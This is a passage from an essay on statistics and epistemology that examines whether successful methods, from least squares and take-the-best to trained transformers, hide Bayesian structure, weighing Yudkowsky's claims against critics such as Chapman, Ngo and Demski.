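E[(d − β)²] = E[d²] − 2E[βd] + E[β²] = 0

and only an estimate that is never wrong could manage that.

One commenter, a Bayesian, replied that least squares is "basically Bayesian" and that anyone who dislikes improper priors can use a very wide proper one. This is right numerically, since a prior variance of 100 gives 1.98 and one of 10,000 gives 1.9998, both too close to 2 to affect any practical decision. The commenter added that a coefficient of a trillion would make anyone recheck the data, so people who use least squares do seem to have some wide prior in mind.

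The frequentist asked which method is approximating which. Here the Bayesian estimate approximates least squares, more closely as the prior becomes less informative. A prior variance of 10,000 also implies a 50% chance that β is more than 67 away from zero, which hardly anyone using least squares believes. Statisticians usually justify least squares by the Gauss–Markov theorem, which needs no prior. If the errors average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated, no other unbiased estimate that is linear in the data has a smaller variance.

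*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* makes a similar complaint about Cox's proportional hazards model, a standard method for analysing survival times. The model's Bayesian justification came later and relies on a prior so odd that nobody would have started from it.

### The complete class theorem

The best formal support for Yudkowsky's claim is the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. It concerns decision rules, which are fixed ways of getting from data to an answer. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well on average whatever the truth is, and better for at least one possible truth. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Wald showed that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is the Bayesian rule for some prior.

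The coin and the sensor that is right 90% of the time make a small example.

| Rule | Errors if heads | Errors if tails | Prior chance of heads that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the sensor | 10% | 10% | 10% to 90% |
| Always answer heads | 0% | 100% | 90% or more |
| Always answer tails | 100% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Believe the opposite of the sensor | 90% | 90% | none |

The last rule has no prior, and the first one dominates it. We can see why this happens in general by plotting each rule as a point, with its errors under heads on one axis and its errors under tails on the other. Choosing between rules at random fills in the space between the points. Admissible rules lie on the lower left edge of the resulting shape, and at any point on that edge a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the prior.

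This is much stronger than observing that a Bayesian expects to do well according to their own prior. If a method isn't Bayesian for any prior, some Bayesian method does at least as well in every possible world. This can matter in practice. In 1956 Charles Stein showed that least squares is inadmissible for estimating three or more averages at once with normal noise, meaning that another rule has a smaller total squared error on average whatever the true values are.

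The usual versions of these theorems, however, require the set of possible truths to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the loss to be convex, or something similar. Without these conditions, some admissible rules can match only improper priors. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* doubts that the theorems matter much when the unknown is an entire function or law of nature, the sort of case Yudkowsky cares about when he writes about Einstein.

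The theorem also allows any prior. The rule "always answer heads" ignores all evidence and is still admissible, since no rule can beat it when the coin lands heads. So being Bayesian for some prior isn't enough to make a rule good. The prior also doesn't need to describe what anyone knows, because it comes from the slope of a line, and that slope measures how the rule trades one kind of error against another.

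An exchange under the 2025 post happens to illustrate this. A commenter thought frequentists had no way to assign a probability to a biased coin they know nothing about. The post's author derived 1/2 by minimizing the worst-case squared error. If you guess c, the squared error can be as large as c² or (1 − c)², and the larger of the two is smallest at c = 1/2. The prior that corresponds to this worst case is that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, but nobody believes that about a coin.

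### Consistency and calibration

The 2025 post mainly argues that an ideal reasoner should be consistent, meaning that it reaches the truth given unlimited data, and calibrated, and that being Bayesian guarantees neither.

Bayesians are usually consistent in simple problems, provided they didn't rule out the truth at the start. Joseph Doob proved more generally that a Bayesian converges on the truth except in a set of cases to which the Bayesian's own prior gives probability zero. That exception is harmless when a few numbers describe the unknown, but David Freedman and Persi Diaconis found that the exceptional set can be large when the unknown is a whole function. Statisticians can avoid this problem by picking priors that meet known conditions. But the post's author notes that choosing a prior for its good properties is frequentist, and differs from writing down what you know.

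The ridge example also shows how Bayesian and frequentist intervals differ in calibration. The Bayesian's 95% interval is the posterior mean plus or minus 1.39. Over repeated samples, it contains the true β 99% of the time if β is 0, 78% if β is 2, and about 1% if β is 5. Averaged over values of β drawn from the prior, the coverage is exactly 95%, so the Bayesian expects to be calibrated however wrong the prior is. The ordinary frequentist interval, the average plus or minus 1.96, contains the true β 95% of the time whatever its value.

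A commenter objected that this blames the method for its misuse, and asked why a prior that captures everything you know would be so far off, with a β of 5 lying five standard deviations from its centre. The author answered that a subjective prior is only an old posterior, so assuming it lies near the truth means assuming that the Bayesian has already done most of the learning. The objection does defend an ideal Bayesian with a good prior, but much of that Bayesian's success is then explained by the quality of the prior, which Bayes's rule doesn't supply.

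The post favors conformal methods, which guarantee calibration with a finite sample. They work with any prediction method. If you have 99 past cases that you didn't use to build the method, you can find the 95th smallest of its errors on them and, for a new case, predict an interval that extends that far on either side of the method's guess. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked, so the interval contains the answer at least 95% of the time. This guarantee is an average over cases, and the interval may miss much more often for a particular kind of case.

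In a sense, conformal prediction has a hidden prior. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves exactly as if an unknown distribution were drawn from a prior and its terms were then sampled independently from that distribution. But the conformal guarantee holds for every such prior, so no particular prior explains why the method works.

The Bayesian commenter replied more generally that calibration and unbiasedness are proxies for what people want from an estimate. Optimising for one of them tends to worsen something else that nobody thought to measure, whereas Bayes narrows the choice to a small set of methods that are sensible overall. This is a good reason to start from Bayes when designing a method, but it doesn't show that every method that works does so because of Bayes.

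### Neural networks

Trained neural networks are a good place to look for hidden Bayes-structure because nobody writes Bayes's rule into them. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on tasks where they could calculate the exact posterior. In one task, each sequence gradually revealed a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network could not have memorised the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings. The uncertainty of its predictions, which should begin at 4.3 bits, differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average, while a plain feed-forward network of equal size was off by 1.85 bits. On hidden Markov models the transformer's error was 0.000075 bits, rising to 0.029 on sequences two and a half times as long as those in training. Agarwal and colleagues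 limit their claim to the function the network computes, in tasks that involve eliminating hypotheses or tracking a hidden state. They expect the match because they trained the network on the log score, and on such tasks the Bayesian prediction has the best possible expected score. General-purpose language models do worse when they answer without step-by-step reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave five of them a prior, the exact probabilities and the results of experiments on made-up proteins. Without reasoning, all five ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right protein than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, the best model matched the Bayesian by writing out Bayes's rule and doing the calculations.

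## Bayes as an ideal for limited minds

Few people write out Bayes's rule when they think, and Yudkowsky doubts that their brains do the calculation for them. The science journalist John Horgan asked him about the hypothesis that the brain is Bayesian in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for Scientific American's blog network. Yudkowsky guessed that the brain might have a few "excitingly Bayesian cylinders", but that much more of it would resemble a car's seat belts and air conditioning.

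In the same interview he called Bayes's theorem "a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition". Someone with a well-calibrated belief that the supermarket is 99% likely to have milk must have started from a good enough prior and met strong enough evidence. He also repeated his 2008 claim in a weaker form. In 2008 the search had to continue until it found the complete Bayesian structure, but now he said that to recognise an apple, a brain must do something "ultimately interpretable" as having a prior and updating on evidence.

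Among rationalists, the community that formed around LessWrong, "Bayesian" came to describe a general style of thinking. Holden Karnofsky, in *Bayesian Mindset*, describes it as trying to approximate an unrealistic ideal, in which every decision rests entirely on probabilities and values. Suppose travel insurance costs $10 and gives you a 1% chance of collecting a $500 refund. It is worth $5 on average, so it isn't worth buying. Karnofsky thinks people can rarely do the full calculation, but he likes the habits that come from attempting it, such as betting on disagreements and checking your calibration. He also warns that the approach has "a thin track record".

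Karnofsky links this mindset to *Rationality: A-Z*, the collection of Yudkowsky's essays, but *Searching for Bayes-Structure* is not among the essays he picks out as central. He barely discusses Bayes's rule, and says he has seldom seen people apply it explicitly to such decisions. His essay is therefore evidence for the influence of Yudkowsky's Bayesianism in general. There is less evidence for the influence of the post itself, though LessWrong's *Law-Thinking* page lists it beside a 2018 essay in which Yudkowsky reworked the idea, and *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* criticises "Looking for Bayes-Structure" by name as a way of doing research.

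### A limit on every method

Yudkowsky's 2018 essay *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* responds to a Twitter exchange in which David Chapman, a former AI researcher, described rationalism as the belief in "one weird trick to correct thinking". Chapman preferred to see rationality as a bag of tricks for different situations. Yudkowsky replied that a truth can govern all the tricks without being a trick itself.

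His main example is a maze. Every solvable maze has a shortest path, but a walker without a map can't tell which turns follow it. Someone with a poor memory may do best to keep one hand on the left wall, which works if connected walls join the start to the exit. The left-hand rule is a tool, while the fact that no route is shorter than the shortest path is a law that holds even for people who have never thought about it.

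Heat engines obey a law of the same kind. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and releases waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of the heat into work. Sadi Carnot described an ideal engine that would reach this limit. A car engine doesn't follow Carnot's cycle, but the same limit applies to it. In the same way, Yudkowsky writes, "you can't get a higher expected score by making any different update" from the Bayesian one.

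In 2008, Yudkowsky was describing what a successful mind must contain. The newer claim sets only a limit on performance, so it is easier to defend but implies nothing about what is inside the mind. Least squares, for example, has no proper prior. That is awkward for someone looking for a Bayesian process in it, but least squares would contradict the newer claim only if it scored better than the limit allows.

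It also needs a qualification, which the log score makes clear. Suppose the evidence has brought your probability of rain to 0.9, and you have to announce a probability r. If p is the chance of rain, your expected score in bits is

p log₂ r + (1 − p) log₂(1 − r)

| Probability announced | Expected score if the chance of rain is 0.9 | Expected score if it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.47 | −1.42 |
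| 0.7 | −0.64 | −1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.80 | −0.97 |

If you think the chance of rain is 0.9, you expect to lose 0.17 bits by announcing 0.7 instead. According to your own model, no announcement has a higher expected score than your actual posterior. But if it rains on only 60% of such days, a forecaster who lowers every 0.9 to 0.7 will outscore you.

A Bayesian with the right model would have announced 0.6, and nobody can beat that on average, but this defense makes the limit depend on a model that perhaps nobody has. Carnot's limit depends on two temperatures, which anyone can measure, and an engineer's mistake about them doesn't change it. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* objects to the comparison for a related reason. No engine can beat Carnot's, whereas some frequentist methods match or beat a subjective Bayesian at things we want from a reasoner, such as calibration.

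Yudkowsky told Horgan that the prior has to be good enough. *Cognitive success* (2014) argues more generally that coherent probabilities protect you from accepting bets that are certain to lose money overall, but that predicting the world well also requires good methods of induction, and no such method is best everywhere.

### Learning from an unreachable ideal

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that the ideal teaches us much about thinking, even if it is correct. In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), he adapts the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about Blockhead, a machine that consists of a gigantic lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table holds the best response to any sequence of inputs the machine could receive in the next million years. Blockhead would act like a perfect superintelligence, but studying it would be a poor way to learn about intelligence, because it only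 looks things up. Even if its only input were one yes-or-no signal per second, covering the first five minutes would take more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Ngo thinks an ideal Bayesian is uninformative for the same reason. The usual model of an ideal Bayesian is Solomonoff induction, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world and gives shorter programs a higher prior. To update, it has to work out what each program predicts, so in effect it simulates every possible universe. People don't think like that, and Ngo sees no reason to expect an operation that matches good reasoning only in the infinite limit to resemble it in other ways.

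One commenter replied with an analogy to the Carnot engine, saying that writing thermodynamic equations on a car's engine won't improve it, but a good engine designer knows them. Another pointed out sarcastically that Ngo's argument would also rule out thermodynamics, which describes the limit of infinitely many particles. Ngo replied that we should trust an idealisation once it has worked in practice. He thought that few models of intelligence had passed that test, and that we easily overrate the mathematics we have because proofs look like concrete progress.

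A third commenter gave an example from work, a large company's spelling and grammar checker that combined a prior with evidence. Its programmers had forgotten this and had spent years adjusting the formula to fit the data. The commenter worked out what the code was calculating and noticed that it raised two of the probabilities to different powers for no apparent reason. The company turned out to have been testing the program partly on its training data. Fixing this and making the two powers equal improved the results, so looking for Bayes-structure helped here. But the final version still used a power other than 1, which departs from Bayes's rule if the probabilities are right. It can be a sensible correction if they aren't, for example when the program counts overlapping evidence twice.

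I think another of Ngo's arguments is stronger. In an imaginary dialogue, Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to consider every far-fetched hypothesis, to calculate her probabilities to many digits, and to stop testing her ideas by making predictions in advance, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from that. Bob, who is a Bayesian, keeps telling her to use common sense instead. Ngo concludes that people rely mostly on their intuitions when they translate the ideal into advice.

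Yudkowsky's maze shows the difficulty. Suppose you are following the left-hand rule, and the maze's owner truthfully tells you that the shortest path goes right. If you turn right once and then go back to the rule, you may walk around a detached block of walls forever. Becoming more like the ideal in one respect can therefore leave a limited mind worse off. Knowing the limit may inspire you to look for a better method, as Yudkowsky says, but you still have to find out whether the new method works.

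### Where hypotheses come from

Chapman had made a more basic objection in *Thinking about thinking* (2013), on his website Meaningness. Before you can apply Bayes's rule, you need a list of hypotheses and some idea of what would count as evidence. Bayesianism takes these as given, and he thinks finding them is often most of the work. When you look for the cause of manic depression, for example, you don't consider each grain of sand in the universe as a possible cause, because you already have some understanding of what a plausible answer would look like.

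The discussion under Ngo's post includes a simpler example, fitting straight lines to data that follow a parabola. Suppose the true relation is y = x², and you measure y at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, getting 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, plus a little noise. A Bayesian who considers only straight lines will settle on a flat one at a height of 2, and will become more certain of it each time you repeat the measurements. An ideal Bayesian would have included parabolas from the start, but a person has to think of them.

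Chapman also offers his own work as a counterexample. For his master's thesis, he used logic and no probability to solve a planning problem in robotics. A robot that moves one block at a time must stack red on green and green on blue, so it has to move the green block first. Yudkowsky could concede this example, since he had already set logical knowledge aside. Chapman's later programs are harder to dismiss because they handled random events and limited information. They checked for the information they needed at the time instead of representing their uncertainty.

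Chapman says anyone can read the code and confirm that it contains no probabilities. That doesn't quite settle whether it is Bayesian, because the hub network for bleggs shows no probabilities either, though each of its weights stands for a likelihood ratio. Chapman thinks that without an account of that kind, crediting a success to unconscious Bayesian reasoning is close to "the God of the gaps", the habit of using God to explain whatever we don't understand. Yudkowsky had given much the same warning when he said "it's Bayesian" could be a mere password.

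Yudkowsky's 2018 essay doesn't address where hypotheses come from, but its reply to Chapman's tweets also applies here. A law can be true without being a recipe, just as Carnot's limit is true even though it doesn't tell anyone how to invent a spark plug. Yudkowsky suspects that there are also laws about how to find good methods, even if nobody knows them yet. This is a good defence of Bayes as a limit. But if Chapman is right that most of the work is in coming up with hypotheses, a theory of updating leaves out most of what makes someone good at finding the truth.

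### Changing your mind without new evidence

Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked on logical uncertainty, questions whether rational people must update by Bayes's rule. The usual argument that they must is that otherwise they are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that you would accept one by one but that together lose you money whatever happens. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020) Demski objects that this argument works only if the bookmaker knows in advance how you will update. It therefore shows only that if you have a plan for how you will change your mind, the plan should be Bayesian. Often you have no such plan. If someone showed you a convincing proof of a theorem you thought was false, you might have to think for a week before you knew what to believe.

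Demski builds on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who began by allowing evidence to be uncertain. Suppose you glimpse an object from the blegg factory in poor light and are 80% sure it is blue. If a blue object has a 90% chance of being a blegg and any other has a 10% chance, Jeffrey's rule puts the chance that this one is a blegg at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A Bayesian can easily accept this by treating the glimpse itself as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of blue.

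Jeffrey's other, more radical proposal lets beliefs change without new evidence, as they do when you think for longer. Your present probability must still equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later, because if you expected to become more confident, you should be more confident now. Your beliefs must also settle eventually, or a bookmaker could repeatedly profit from their swings.

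Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that beliefs settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but you consider only two hypotheses, that it lands heads a third of the time or two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the odds will swing back and forth forever. Most of the time you will be nearly sure of one hypothesis, and your average log score will be about −1.08 bits per toss. Someone who ignored the tosses and always said 50% would score −1.

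The obvious remedy is to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Demski replies that a critic can then invent another troublesome sequence, such as 5 heads, 25 tails, 125 heads and so on, and the Bayesian can add another hypothesis. He isn't sure who would win, but he thinks a reasoner should notice that its beliefs are swinging pointlessly, even without a hypothesis that explains the swings.

Demski still calls his view Bayesian because it treats probabilities as degrees of belief. A stricter Bayesian could insist that every change of mind has hidden evidence behind it, as you might suppose about a roommate whose opinions keep shifting and whose observations you can't see. But if you can add hidden evidence wherever you need it, you can describe almost any change of mind as a Bayesian update, so the description no longer rules out much.

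### Take-the-best

Perhaps the best practical test of the ideal comes from simple rules that do well by ignoring information. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long studied such rules. For example, a baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without estimating the ball's speed, its spin or the wind. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that such rules are sometimes more accurate than methods that use more information, even when gathering and processing that information takes no time or effort.

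Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things has more of something. Suppose you want to know which of two German cities is larger, and you have a list of clues, such as whether a city is a capital and whether it has a major football team. You rank the clues by validity, which is how often a clue is right when it distinguishes between two cities. If being a capital distinguishes 40 pairs and is right for 36, its validity is 90%. You then go down the list until a clue favours one city, choose that city and ignore the remaining clues.

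In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published a comparison of take-the-best and linear regression on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago schools had the higher dropout rate. The average accuracies below are from *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics*, Collins's review of the book that reported the comparison.

| Method | Accuracy on known data | Accuracy on new data | Clues used on average |
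|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Linear regression | 77% | 68% | 7.7 |

Regression fitted the known data better but predicted worse, because it had fitted some of the noise. But the conditions favoured the simple rule. Many of the data sets had only 10 to 30 examples, and regression received only the direction of each clue. When it could use the actual quantities, the two methods tied at 76%. The dropout data covered 57 schools, half of them used for training, and had 18 variables. Collins says in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings* that nobody should expect a regression to work under those conditions. In a later round of the contest, Bayesian networks, which need far more computation, beat take-the-best by three percentage points.

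Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) make the most direct attempt to find Bayes in these rules, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They begin with tallying, an even simpler rule that counts how many clues favour each side and treats them all as equally important. They then use ridge regression with its normal prior, but assume that the direction of each clue is already known, which removes the half of the prior that points the wrong way. As the prior gets narrower, all the weights shrink towards zero, but they also become equal. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.01 before half of it is removed, for example, every weight ends up near 0.008. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which side wins, so in the limit the method is tallying.

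This is a strange sort of Bayesian, since its prior is so strong that no amount of data can change its mind.

To derive take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues use a different prior, which makes the model ignore overlap between clues. In the limit, each clue's weight depends only on its validity. But they have to add a separate decision rule to make the model follow the strongest clue and disregard the others. With another decision rule, the same weights give a version of tallying. So the Bayesian explanation leaves out part of take-the-best, much as it left out the lasso's step of taking the peak of the posterior.

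Priors of moderate strength use all the information but give the data less weight than ordinary regression does. On all 20 data sets, some moderate prior predicted better than the simple rule. The advantage of simplicity also depends on having little data. When Parpart and colleagues reanalysed house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression with 20 training examples and lost to it with 100.

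This mostly helps the Bayesian side. It explains that the simple rules work because their built-in assumptions are roughly right for these problems, and it correctly suggests how to improve on them. It also undercuts Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that discarding free information can be better than using it, since regression's errors came from giving a small sample too much weight. But Parpart and colleagues identified the best priors by checking which ones predicted the test data most accurately, and a person making a prediction hasn't seen that data. Someone with 20 examples and a few seconds to decide may still do best with take-the-best. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people use such rules because anything better takes too much computation, or whether their brains weigh all the clues and only appear to ignore most of them.
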